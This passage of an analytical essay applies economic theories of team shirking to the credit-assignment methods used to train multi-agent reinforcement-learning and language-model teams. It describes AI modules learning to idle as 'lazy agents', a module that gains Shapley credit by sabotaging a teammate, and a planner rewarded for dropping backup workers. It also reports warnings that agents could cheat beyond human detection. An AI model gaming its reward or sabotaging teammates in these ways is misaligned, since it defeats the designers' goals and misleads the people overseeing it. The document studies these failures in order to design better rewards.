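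Grosse and colleagues cite broader evidence for the same conclusion. Most studies of worker-owned and profit-sharing firms find higher effort and fewer supervisors than average. These firms chose their own arrangements, so they may be the ones where sharing works best.

### Cashiers who can see one another

Supermarket cashiers on fixed pay can easily free-ride. Customers join the shortest queue, so a cashier who slows down leaves more customers to her colleagues, and a manager can see the queues more easily than he can tell who is causing them. Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, used scanner records from a large supermarket chain to study how cashiers respond to one another. The company had the same records but had never used them to measure individual cashiers.

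In their 2006 draft, Mas and Moretti used two years of scanner records showing how many items each cashier scanned and exactly how long each transaction took. They compared ten-minute changes in each cashier's speed with changes in the usual speed of the colleagues on duty as people came and went. The stores fixed their schedules two weeks ahead, and fast cashiers didn't tend to arrive just before a rush, so the timing of their arrivals was nearly random.

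When a fast colleague arrived, the other cashiers sped up, whereas they would have slowed down if free-riding had been the stronger force. When the colleagues on duty were 10 per cent faster on average, a cashier worked 1.5 per cent faster according to the published article (1.7 per cent in the draft). Most of the gain came from cashiers who were slower than average, and slow colleagues rarely held back the fast ones.

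The layout of the registers helps to explain why. A cashier sped up when a fast colleague could see her, and more so if the two often worked the same shifts. If enthusiasm were contagious, she would have sped up when she could see the fast colleague. The draft also reports that the arrival of any cashier, fast or slow, made the people she could see work faster and the people she couldn't see work slower. This result is the most informative for the theory because it shows two forces at once. Cashiers left work to a newcomer who couldn't watch them, as the simple theory predicts, and worked faster when the newcomer could watch them, as Kandel and Lazear's account of peer pressure predicts.

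Peers seem to matter less when the work isn't shared. *Peers and Motivation at Work* finds that tea pickers in Malawi collected about 0.3 per cent more a day when the pickers near them were 10 per cent more able, a fifth of the effect among cashiers. Among the pickers, the effect was large for women and too small to distinguish from zero for men. The cashiers' shared work may explain why their effect was larger, though a tea field and a supermarket differ in many other ways.

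These findings don't show what happens in large teams. Grosse and colleagues kept every team at five members. If a hundred people played the same game without monitoring, each contributed token would return 0.03 to its owner instead of 0.6. Peer pressure would probably weaken too, since nobody can watch ninety-nine colleagues.

### Social loafing

Psychologists study social loafing, a close relative of shirking in which people try less hard in a group than they would alone. In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in a meta-analysis and found the effect to be "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations", according to Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. So people hold back in groups, but by much less than the ten equal sharers in Holmström's model.

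The Decision Lab's *Social Loafing* reports that the meta-analysis found more loafing among men than women, in Western countries than Eastern ones, and on simple tasks than complex ones. The simple theory doesn't explain the differences by sex and culture, because a member's share of the output doesn't depend on either. Karau and Williams proposed instead that people try less when they doubt that their effort will lead to a result they value. People in a group have more reason for doubt because they can't be sure that the others will do their part.

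People also dislike being exploited. Simply Psychology describes a study by Kerr in which participants who believed their partner was capable but lazy sharply cut their own effort, even when the task needed it. Psychologists call this the sucker effect. The fast cashiers didn't respond to slow colleagues this way, perhaps because they thought those colleagues were less able rather than lazy, or because they had customers waiting.

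### What depends on fatigue, pay or reputation

Software doesn't get tired, earn wages or feel ashamed, so it matters which of these findings depend on such things.

Free-riding can be tempting even when work isn't tiring. The students in Erfurt had a reason to free-ride because they could keep any token they didn't contribute. Suppose each unit of work a module does lowers its own score by 1 and raises it by 0.6, its share of the result. Training that raises this score will push the module towards doing nothing, for the same reason that a selfish student keeps his tokens.

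Much of what kept people working despite the temptation is less likely to carry over to AI modules. Reputation mattered to the cashiers, who responded to colleagues who could see them and would meet them again. A trained policy has no reputation to protect unless its teammates can remember what it did and treat it accordingly. The students' willingness to pay for monitoring seems to have come partly from character, since those who contributed more in the first round tended to buy more monitoring later. A policy trained from scratch has no such character, but a language model may have picked up something like it from human writing. Testing this would require experiments on the models themselves.

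Selection among workers depends on people being free to choose jobs, usually by considering pay and coworkers. A designer can get a similar effect without either incentive by dropping agents that work badly together.

The benefit of complementary skills doesn't depend on fatigue, pay or reputation. If a reviewer catches bugs that the coder misses, the program improves whether the two are people or models, and a score for the whole program rewards the help. The part of the garment plant's gain that came from workers helping one another is therefore the most likely to have a counterpart in software.

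The sucker effect probably comes from resentment, but a module could behave the same way without it. If the coder ignores every plan, a better plan doesn't raise the team's score, so the planner gets no signal to improve. An observer would see two modules contributing little and might wrongly conclude that the planner was retaliating.

A designer can assign one module to monitor the others without having to persuade it. She still has to pay for the computation it uses, and the price of monitoring made a large difference in Erfurt.

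## What the theory predicts for modules trained on a shared reward

Holmström's ten partners work too little because each bears the full burden of his own effort but gets only a tenth of what it produces. Neither condition needs to hold for a module, because whoever designs the training decides what score each module receives and whether work lowers that score. But modules can contribute too little even when each receives the whole score and work doesn't lower it.

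### A reward that can be copied

Holmström's theorem assumes a balanced budget, meaning that the members' shares add up to what the team produces. A firm that makes $10 can't pay $10 to each of its ten workers, because it would need $100. A training reward doesn't have this limit, because it is only a number in a computer's memory. If a program passes 80 per cent of its tests, the training code can give the planner, the coder and the tester 0.8 each. These rewards add up to 2.4 rather than 0.8, so the theorem doesn't cover such a team.

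Giving each module a copy of the full reward would work even if effort reduced the module's payoff. In the earlier example, each partner chose an effort of 0.1 because he received a tenth of the output. If effort reduced a module's payoff in the same way, but the module received the whole output, it would choose 1, the efficient level. The designer doesn't need a target, fines or an outsider who might profit from the team's failure.

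A designer could also divide the score among the modules, as a firm would. If the modules have no penalties of their own, this makes little difference, because a tenth of the score ranks the possible actions in the same order as the whole score. The learning signal shrinks, but a higher learning rate compensates. Dividing the score does harm when a module also has its own penalty that doesn't shrink with the score.

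These predictions assume that training moves each module towards whatever raises its own score, much as economists assume that workers pursue their pay. Gradient training does roughly that, but in small steps from wherever the module starts. It can miss an improvement that requires two modules to change at once.

### Poor outcomes without shirking

Modules that share one reward and bear no private costs play a common-payoff game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that the best joint policy in such a game is always an equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing its policy alone. If a module could raise its own reward by doing less, it would raise every module's reward, and the original joint policy would not have been the best one.

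A poor joint policy can also be an equilibrium. Suppose a planner and a coder can each use an old or a new format for plans, and both receive the score in the table.

| | Coder uses old format | Coder uses new format |
|---|---|---|
| Planner uses old format | 0 | −5 |
| Planner uses new format | −5 | 10 |

If both use the old format, either would lose 5 by switching alone, so neither switches, although both would gain 10 by switching together. This is a coordination failure rather than shirking, since the game contains no effort and no conflict of interest. Garrido-Merchán shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large, because the number in the bottom right corner has no upper limit.

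Modules that start from random behaviour would learn to use the new format, because in this game the better equilibrium is also the safer one. With a teammate who picks a format at random, the new format earns 2.5 on average and the old one −2.5, and the new format is the better choice as soon as the teammate uses it more than a quarter of the time. Garrido-Merchán uses a game of this form to illustrate how learners that explore independently tend to settle on the safer equilibrium rather than the better one, but these payoffs don't separate the two. The bad outcome is mainly a risk for modules that begin with a shared habit of using the old format, as two copies of the same language model might.

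With a third action, even modules that start from scratch can get stuck. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised for studying such learners, both modules receive these payoffs:

| | Second module plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module plays A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| First plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
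| First plays C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

While the second module is still choosing at random, the first averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to play A. For the same reason, the second learns to play C, and together they score 5. The second module then finds that switching to B raises the score to 6, after which the first finds that switching to B raises it to 7. They stop there because any change that either makes alone lowers the score. To reach 11, both would have to switch at the same time, and they risk scoring −30 while learning to do so.

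*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this slide under its usual name, relative overgeneralisation. The modules avoid a good action because it does badly on average when combined with whatever the teammate is doing. According to *QSIM* (2026), many algorithms still fail to settle on 11 or stay at one of the safer outcomes.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes a related game in which two modules each choose left, middle or right. They score 10 if one goes left and the other right, 2 if both choose the middle, a penalty $k$ if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. If a module's teammate chooses at random, going left or right scores $(10+k)/3$ on average and choosing the middle scores 2/3. When $k$ is below −8, the middle has the higher average, so the modules have reason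 to learn it even though they then score 2 instead of 10. The benchmark includes penalties as severe as −100.

A module that seems to do nothing useful may not be under-contributing, because it may be playing its part in the best available policy. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If splitting up scores −2, they should follow their signals, which scores 5.36 on average. If splitting up scores −20, following the signals averages −0.4, so they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

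### Teammates as noise

A shared reward tells a module how the team did, and the module has to work out its own effect from that. Suppose each of $n$ modules contributes 0 or 1 to a sum, as if by tossing a coin, and the sum is the shared reward. Each contribution adds exactly 1. To discover this from the reward alone, a module can compare its average reward in the episodes where it contributed with its average in the episodes where it didn't. After $T$ episodes it has about $T/2$ of each. The contributions of the other $n-1$ modules have a total variance of $(n-1)/4$, so the difference between the two averages has variance

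$$\frac{(n-1)/4}{T/2}+\frac{(n-1)/4}{T/2}=\frac{n-1}{T}$$

and a standard error of $\sqrt{(n-1)/T}$. If an effect counts as detected when it is three standard errors from zero, the module needs $T = 9(n-1)$ episodes.

| Modules | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 891 |
| 1,000 | 8,991 |

All the modules can learn from the same episodes, so a thousand modules need about 9,000 episodes in total, not 9,000 each. That many episodes are easy to run in a toy game, but they would use about 1.2 billion tokens if each used as many as the software-repair task that Zhang cites. Smaller contributions are also much harder to detect, so a module that adds 0.1 where its teammates add 1 needs a hundred times as many episodes.

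Noise leaves a module near where it started or moves it about at random, rather than pushing it towards idleness in particular. In the coin-toss game, a module that has learned nothing still contributes half the time.

The same growth appears in the gradients that real training methods use. Kuba, Wen and colleagues prove in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) that the extra variance due to teammates grows in proportion to their number and to the square of how much their exploratory actions affect the outcome. Yang and Liu measured this growth in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), using a game where each agent assigns one unit of demand to a resource and all share the penalty for congestion. The variance of one agent's gradient rose from 8.9 with five agents to 5,700 with 1,500 agents.

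Yang and Liu also trained simulated job dispatchers to place work on servers. With two dispatchers, their new method did about as well as two standard ones. With ten, the standard methods scored around −29 and the new one −9.7, although the standard methods had trained two and a half times as long. The new method also uses a mathematical model of the servers, so the gap reflects that extra knowledge as well as the lower noise.

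### Global and local rewards

Comparing averages is crude. If the training code records what every module did in every episode, it can solve for all the contributions together. In the noiseless coin-toss game, about a thousand well-chosen episodes are enough for a thousand modules. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) ask how far any method could reduce the number of episodes needed.

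In their game, each of $n$ agents has two actions, one right and one wrong. The right action earns a local reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The learner sees only the average of these rewards, which can take $n+1$ different values. After $m$ trials it has therefore seen one of at most $(n+1)^m$ possible records, and it can't produce more different policies than there are records. If a coin toss decided which action is right for each agent, any one policy is very unlikely to be nearly perfect. The learner needs enough possible records to make up for this. To be sure of coming within a small margin of the best score, less than 0.05, it needs at least

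$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n+\ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials in the worst case. For a thousand agents this is about 46, far below the 8,991 episodes in the table, so better methods have plenty of room to save. But the minimum still grows almost in proportion to $n$, and no algorithm can get below it using the global reward alone. Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights, which they say might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm. The formula itself gives about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

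If each agent sees its own local reward, one trial is enough to solve the game, because an agent that earns 0 knows the other action is right. Bagnell and Ng prove more generally that, with local rewards, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, even when agents' situations change over time and depend on those of their neighbours. More agents mean more estimates that could go wrong, but each additional trial cuts the chance of a bad estimate by a roughly constant factor, so a few more trials make up for many more agents. The proof assumes that each agent has a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that its exploration covers every local situation often enough. Bagnell and Ng acknowledge that the last assumption is fairly strong.

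They also trained agents to reboot computers in a ring, where a crash makes the neighbouring machines more likely to crash. Agents that learned from local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than a hundred agents. With the global reward, the number of examples needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

Agents that learn quickly from local rewards may not learn the best cooperative policy, as Bagnell and Ng note of their own local learner. *Locality Matters* (2021) compared methods on teams of 15 agents and found that independent learners with local rewards learned fast but settled on a worse solution, because each pursued its own reward. Bagnell and Ng's model also assumes that the global reward is an average of parts that belong to separate agents. Team production has no such parts, so a designer who wants local rewards has to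 invent a proxy for them.

### When teammates already solve the task

Suppose a careful reviewer can repair half the programs that a coder gets wrong. If the coder succeeds half the time, the reviewer raises the team's success rate from 50 to 75 per cent. By the same three-standard-error rule, about 126 episodes are enough to show that careful reviewing helps. If the coder has improved to 95 per cent, an equally skilled reviewer has fewer failures to repair and can raise the rate only to 97.5 per cent. Detecting that gain takes about 2,070 episodes.

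If the coder succeeds every time, the reviewer has nothing to learn from. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so in this case every advantage is zero and no module's weights change.

An idle reviewer does the team no harm as long as the coder keeps succeeding. The harm appears when the tasks become harder or the coder is replaced, because the reviewer never learned to review. It can also appear during training if the coder improves first and then stops at 95 per cent, since the reviewer's help would still be useful but the signal for learning to review is now weak. Researchers use the term "lazy agent" for a module that contributes little while its teammates do most of the work.

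### Penalties and selection

Designers often charge a module for the tokens or steps it uses, and this gives it something like the worker's private cost. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, restates Holmström's argument for this case. Checking a claim or flagging a risk uses tokens, time and computing power, and the benefit often goes to another agent. Let $Y$ be the team's output, $e_i$ the effort of agent $i$, $c_i$ its cost and $\alpha_i$ the share of the output that the agent receives. More effort is worthwhile for the team but unattractive to the agent if

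$$\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} < c_i'(e_i) < \frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i}.$$

If the agent receives a full copy of the output, $\alpha_i$ is 1 and the two inequalities can't both hold. A penalty on tokens is therefore harmless in this model if the module receives the whole team score and the penalty matches the tokens' actual cost to the team.

Suppose a reviewer's check raises the expected score by 0.03 and uses tokens worth 0.02. If the reviewer receives the full score minus a penalty of 0.02 for the tokens, checking raises its reward by 0.01. If four modules split the score equally, its share of the gain is only 0.0075, which is less than the penalty, so it skips the check. Economists call this shirking. The reviewer also skips the check if it receives the full score but the designer sets the penalty at 0.04, twice what the tokens are worth. A designer who isn't sure how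 large the penalty should be can penalize every module for the whole team's tokens, as *JADE* does with the cost of a run. An error in the penalty then changes what the whole team aims for, but the modules still share the same goal.

Full copying is less reliable when the team scores only if everyone succeeds. Malenfant points out that an all-or-nothing reward gives no marginal credit to any single act. Suppose the team scores 1 if every module takes a certain step and 0 otherwise, and each module that takes the step has 0.02 deducted from its own score. Suppose also that early in training each module takes the step half the time. In a team of four, taking the step raises the expected team score by $0.5^3$, or 0.125, well above the 0.02 deduction. In a team of ten, it raises the expected team score by only $0.5^9$, about 0.002, so each module learns to stop taking the step. If all ten took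 the step every time, each would receive 0.98 and none would gain by stopping.

Selection can favour idle modules even where training would teach them to work. For example, four modules might all receive the same team score, which is 0.3 plus 0.15 for each module that works, while working subtracts 0.1 from a module's individual score. When all four work, each ends up with 0.8. If one stops, it gets 0.75, so ordinary training would teach it to work again. But its three working teammates get only 0.65. A designer who copies the module with the highest individual score will therefore copy the idle one, and each module in a team made only of its copies scores 0.3.

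Modules on the same team receive the same shared reward, so they differ only in how much effort each one spends, and selecting among them favors those that do less work. The designer can avoid this by selecting whole teams, since a team whose modules all work outperforms one whose modules idle.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a more extreme case, Ely and Szentes's model of a whole economy in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish sound machines from "mutant" ones that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model concerns markets, not training, but there too the kind of machine that spreads fastest comes to dominate, whatever its value to people.

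### Backpropagation as metering

Inside a single differentiable network, measuring contributions takes little computation. A layer's output is its input $x$ multiplied by a matrix of weights $W$, which takes about one multiplication per weight. Backpropagation then supplies an error signal $\delta$, the rate at which the final error changes with each of the layer's outputs. Multiplying $\delta$ by the transposed matrix, $W^{\top}\delta$, gives the signal for the layer before, and $\delta x^{\top}$ gives the gradient for every weight in this layer. Each of these products also takes about one multiplication per weight, so the backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, however many weights the network has.

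Without backpropagation, the computer would have to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network to see what changes, which would take a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation avoids these runs because all the weights in a layer use the same error signal, which the computer calculates only once. The main extra requirement is memory, since the computer must store the intermediate results of the forward calculation until the backward one uses them.

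This is close to metering in Alchian and Demsetz's sense, and it covers even the smallest parts of the network. It also removes the noise from teammates. In the coin-toss game, a module had to average over everything the others might be doing. A derivative holds the others at their actual values, so differentiating the sum gives each module a contribution of exactly 1 after a single episode.

Yang and Liu's method extends some of this to agents that act separately. It uses a mathematical model to calculate an efficient state of the system, such as a well-balanced load on each server, and measures how far the actual state $x$ is from this reference state $\tilde{x}$. By the chain rule, the signal for agent $i$ is

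$$\langle x-\tilde{x},\, z_i\rangle,$$

where $z_i$ describes how the agent's action changes the state. A dispatcher that sends a job to an overloaded server gets a bad mark even if the system as a whole had a good day. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from a hundred agents onwards. With 1,500 dispatchers, training took about 35 minutes on a laptop. But somebody has to supply a model whose reference state really does point towards better performance. Engineers have such models for server loads and power grids, but nobody has one for how a team of agents should write a good program.

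Derivatives are no longer available once modules exchange text, because a planner chooses between distinct words and can't change a word by a small amount. Tools such as compilers and web searches also return results without derivatives. When different companies train and run the modules separately, they don't share the weights needed to calculate derivatives across modules. Training then has to rely on sampled scores, which are noisy.

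Records of what the modules did can't always replace the missing derivatives, as Zhang proves with a small example. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether an agent performs a check, and every run succeeds. The check may have saved every run that included it, and would have done no harm in the others. Alternatively, the runs with a check may have been going to succeed anyway, and a check would have ruined the others. Checking raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, but the records are identical, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

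Telling the two cases apart requires restoring the situation just before the agent acted and trying the other action. This is difficult when a run has already changed files or websites. Feeding the same text back into a language model doesn't exactly restore its internal state either. When several agents work together, changing one action may change what the others do next. Only seven of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full address this last difficulty.

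### What economists expect of AI teams

Hadfield and Koh's chapter in a handbook on the economics of AI starts from the same premise as the argument about copied rewards. They observe that most people dislike work, whereas AI agents' reward functions "can ostensibly be designed to prevent shirking", which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. If so, one of the usual limits on firm size would weaken, and a few very large firms might take over work that many smaller ones do now.

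Modules trained on a shared reward have no incentive to shirk if the designer can copy the reward to each of them and weigh the costs correctly. Someone still has to monitor them, because modules can perform badly without shirking. Three modules may get stuck with a poor convention, for example, or a reviewer may never learn to review. The designer also has to know whether the reward measures the right thing. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that can't cover every situation, and write that the agents may be optimizing, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

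They return to Holmström when they discuss teams that mix people and AI. They note that designers might be able to remove an AI agent's incentive to shirk, but that people may struggle to control agents they don't understand. AI agents might monitor other AI agents better than people can, because they can keep up with their speed and complexity. But that speed and complexity could let agents cheat in ways that no person would detect.

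## Methods for estimating each module's contribution

A shared reward aligns every module's goal with the team's, but it doesn't show which modules earned it. Suppose a team has three modules. Module A is essential, while B and C are interchangeable, like two search agents that find the same documents. The output is 1 if A and at least one of B and C work, and 0 otherwise. When all three work, a shared reward gives each of them 1. If C returns nonsense while A and B still work, the output is still 1, and C still receives a reward of 1.

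Giving every module the shared reward takes no extra runs and assumes nothing about how the modules interact, so it is still the usual starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) compares 21 methods and systems as of May 2026. All of them use the team's reward directly, and most add a finer signal for one kind of unit, such as an agent, a role or a message. Many of these signals adapt ideas first developed for robots and games.

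### Removing one module at a time

The simplest way to find out what a module contributed is to run the team again without it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace this idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work of 2001. If $G$ is the joint output, $a$ the list of actions that all the modules took, and $c_i$ a default action for module $i$, such as doing nothing, then the module's difference reward is

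$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $a_{-i}$ means that the other modules' actions stay as they were. Without A the output falls from 1 to 0, so A's difference reward is 1. Without B the output is still 1, because C covers for it, so B's difference reward is 0. The same goes for C.

Wolpert and Tumer proposed two tests for a module's reward. They call a reward factored if any change to the module's action alone that raises its reward also raises the team's output. A reward of one point per comment fails this test, because a reviewer can raise it by adding a comment that doesn't improve the program. The second test, learnability, is whether the reward depends mainly on the module's own action rather than its teammates' actions. A shared reward is factored, but its learnability gets worse as the team grows.

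The difference reward is factored because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on what module $i$ did. It is also much easier to learn from than a shared reward. In the coin-toss game with a thousand modules, which took 8,991 episodes under a shared reward, a difference reward gives every module's exact effect after one episode and a thousand replays, one for each module. The replays are unnecessary if the designer has a formula for the output.

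A difference reward can reduce noise, but it gives a module the same average incentive as a shared reward. Suppose A always works and C works 90 per cent of the time, so B's work matters in the remaining 10 per cent. Working then raises B's average reward by 0.1 under either reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, that subtracting a score the module can't affect leaves its expected gradient unchanged. The variance falls only if that score is a better baseline than zero.

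The credits of 1, 0 and 0 therefore correctly measure only how much output would be lost if each module alone were removed. Once B and C both work every time, neither would lose credit by stopping. If the designer drops every module with zero credit, or if training makes large changes to both spares at once, both may stop and the output falls to 0. If only B stops, the next replay gives C a credit of 1, and C has an incentive to keep working. Changing one module at a time and then measuring again is safer.

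### Predicting the result of a replay

Robots can't easily go back to the moment before a mistake, so researchers trained neural networks to predict what a replay would have shown. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a critic, a network that estimates the team's expected score $Q(s,a)$ for any combination of actions. It then compares the module's action with what the module usually does:

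$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big).$$

Suppose module A's teammates are working and A works 90 per cent of the time. The sum is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so A gets a credit of 0.1 when it works and −0.9 when it doesn't. B gets 0 either way as long as C is working. COMA needs no extra runs of the team, but the critic has to evaluate every action the module might have taken. This is easy for a robot with six moves, but there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-word messages from a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

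Value decomposition also learns from the shared reward without replays. It splits the predicted team score into a separate value for each module, and each module then picks the action that maximizes its own value. Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced value-decomposition networks (VDN) in 2017, partly to deal with lazy agents. In VDN, the team's value is the sum of the modules' values.

A sum can't represent interchangeable modules. If the team tries all eight combinations of working and idle modules equally often, the best-fitting sum is

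$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 A + \tfrac14 B + \tfrac14 C,$$

where each letter is 1 if the module works and 0 if it doesn't. This gives the right output when all three work. It also predicts an output of ½ when A works alone, although the team then produces nothing. The modules still learn to work, because each has a positive coefficient, but the coefficients misstate what a missing module would cost.

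QMIX, a successor by Tabish Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a network that can combine the modules' values in any way, provided that raising one module's value never lowers the team's. That is flexible enough for A, B and C, since no module does harm by working, but not for the planner and coder that had to agree on a format, because the better format for the planner depends on which one the coder uses.

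Li and colleagues doubt that such assumptions suit language models, because the effect of a message depends heavily on context. The approach is still used where there are few choices or the model is deliberately simple. Zhang lists Agent Q-Mix, which uses QMIX to decide which agents should communicate. COSAC, the method for training a planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer, fits a sum of per-agent terms to scores the team has already received.

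### Averaging over all the possible teams

Removing B makes no difference while C is there, and removing C makes no difference while B is there, but removing both is fatal. The Shapley value takes this into account by asking what each module adds to every smaller team. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, define it as a weighted average over those smaller teams. An equivalent method is to add the modules one at a time in every possible order and average what module $i$ adds when it arrives:

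$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\big[v(P_r\cup\{i\}) - v(P_r)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of modules, $r$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, $P_r$ is the team already in place when module $i$ arrives, and $v$ gives a team's score. In the example, the module that turns the output from 0 to 1 adds 1 and the others add 0. Three modules have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Module that completes the team |
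|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the team in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. The values add up to the output of 1, identical modules get the same credit, and a module that never changes the output gets 0. Difference rewards don't generally add up to the output. If two men can lift a crate only together, each has a difference reward of one crate, whereas the Shapley value gives each half.

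Shapley values solve the problem of the two spares, but they can reward a module for redundant work. If B starts working while C already works, B's reward rises from 0 to 1/6 while the output stays at 1, so the reward isn't factored. If working takes 0.1 off B's payoff, B would still work even though the team gains nothing. The designer may want this redundancy if modules sometimes break down, but she can also include breakdowns in the score so that the difference reward reflects them.

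C has an incentive to sabotage B. If B fails, A and C are both essential and get ½ each, so C's reward triples although the team produces as much as before. Under Shapley values, a module can therefore gain from sabotage when the team has a spare. Yang and colleagues argue that it can't, because sabotage shrinks the total that the modules divide, but that is true only when every module is needed.

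Calculating the modules' Shapley values exactly requires the score of every possible team, and $n$ modules can form $2^n$ teams, including the empty one. To reduce the computation, one can estimate the values by sampling $m$ random orders and adding the modules one by one in each, which takes $m \times n$ evaluations.

| Modules | Removing each module once | Exact Shapley values | 100 sampled orders |
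|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 10,000 |

A hundred orders may not be enough, because each module's share shrinks as the team grows. If twenty equally important modules produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.05. If the output in each order rises from 0 to 1 when one particular module joins, the standard error after 100 orders is about 0.02, almost half the Shapley value. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 1,900 orders, or 38,000 evaluations. If each evaluation used as many tokens as the software-repair task that Zhang cites, assigning credit for one episode would take about 5 billion tokens. Language models also give different answers on different runs, so each team's score is uncertain too.

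Yang and colleagues describe how to evaluate a team of language-model agents with some members removed. The system replays the original record up to the first turn of a removed agent. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, while each removed agent contributes either nothing or the output of a fixed stand-in. The Shapley values add up to the full team's score only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins would score 0. If the stand-ins alone would score 0.3 and the real team scores 1, the values add up to only 0.7. The proposal is theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave experiments for later.

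### Replaying teams of language models

Agents that communicate in text are easier to replay than robots. Chen and colleagues show that a replay gives an unbiased estimate if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory contents and decisions about which agent acts when. The system can also redraw a random component from its known distribution, though this adds noise. They offer no guarantee when there is hidden state, such as a website that has changed since the original run.

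Two recent methods remove agents one at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner that hands subtasks to workers, all of them played by one model under different prompts. The reward for a worker is a weighted sum of the shared reward, a score for valid tool calls and a marginal credit

$$R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

which is the score of the run $\tau$ minus its score after masking worker $m$. Despite its name, "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution", SHARP calculates this credit by masking only one worker at a time. If A, B and C were workers, their marginal credits would be 1, 0 and 0, as with any difference reward.

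The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero. With workers A, B and C, this average is 1/3. If the planner stopped calling C, B would become essential, and the average would rise to 1 with no change in the output. The formula therefore rewards a planner for removing backup workers.

SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, the best earlier multi-agent system in the comparison, uses a broadcast reward and averaged 30.81 per cent. SHARP's gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, or 5.7 per cent, while the paper's headline gain of 14.05 per cent is an average over several multi-agent systems. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.00 per cent to 47.60 when only the planner received marginal credit, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did.

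SHARP also raised the proportion of worker calls that helped from 11.03 to 12.96 per cent and cut the proportion that did harm from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. By this measure, about 83 per cent of calls still made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the work may therefore be redundant. Some of it surely is, but masking one worker at a time can't distinguish a useless worker from one of two good workers that found the same fact.

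Li and colleagues apply the same idea to a pair of agents, a Thinker that reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver that answers it. Their method, CCPO, has the Solver also try the problem alone and credits the Thinker with the difference between the pair's result and the Solver's own. The Solver needs another kind of signal because removing it leaves no answer to grade.

With each of four models, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to those used in training. On AMC23, a harder set, it scored 10 to 15 points higher with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. However, 12.5 points on AMC23 is only five problems, and each figure comes from a single training run. CCPO also used extra computation for the Solver's solo attempts, so the comparison favours it somewhat. Removing the trained Thinker lowered accuracy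 on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models that Li and colleagues tested this way.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent changes what the others read. A Solver used to receiving a page of reasoning may do badly with a blank page, and the removed agent then gets credit for preventing that confusion. More replays don't reduce this error. The error shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect the comparisons between agents that a designer would need to decide which one to drop.

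C3 replaces a message instead of deleting it. The system returns to the point just before an agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other messages.

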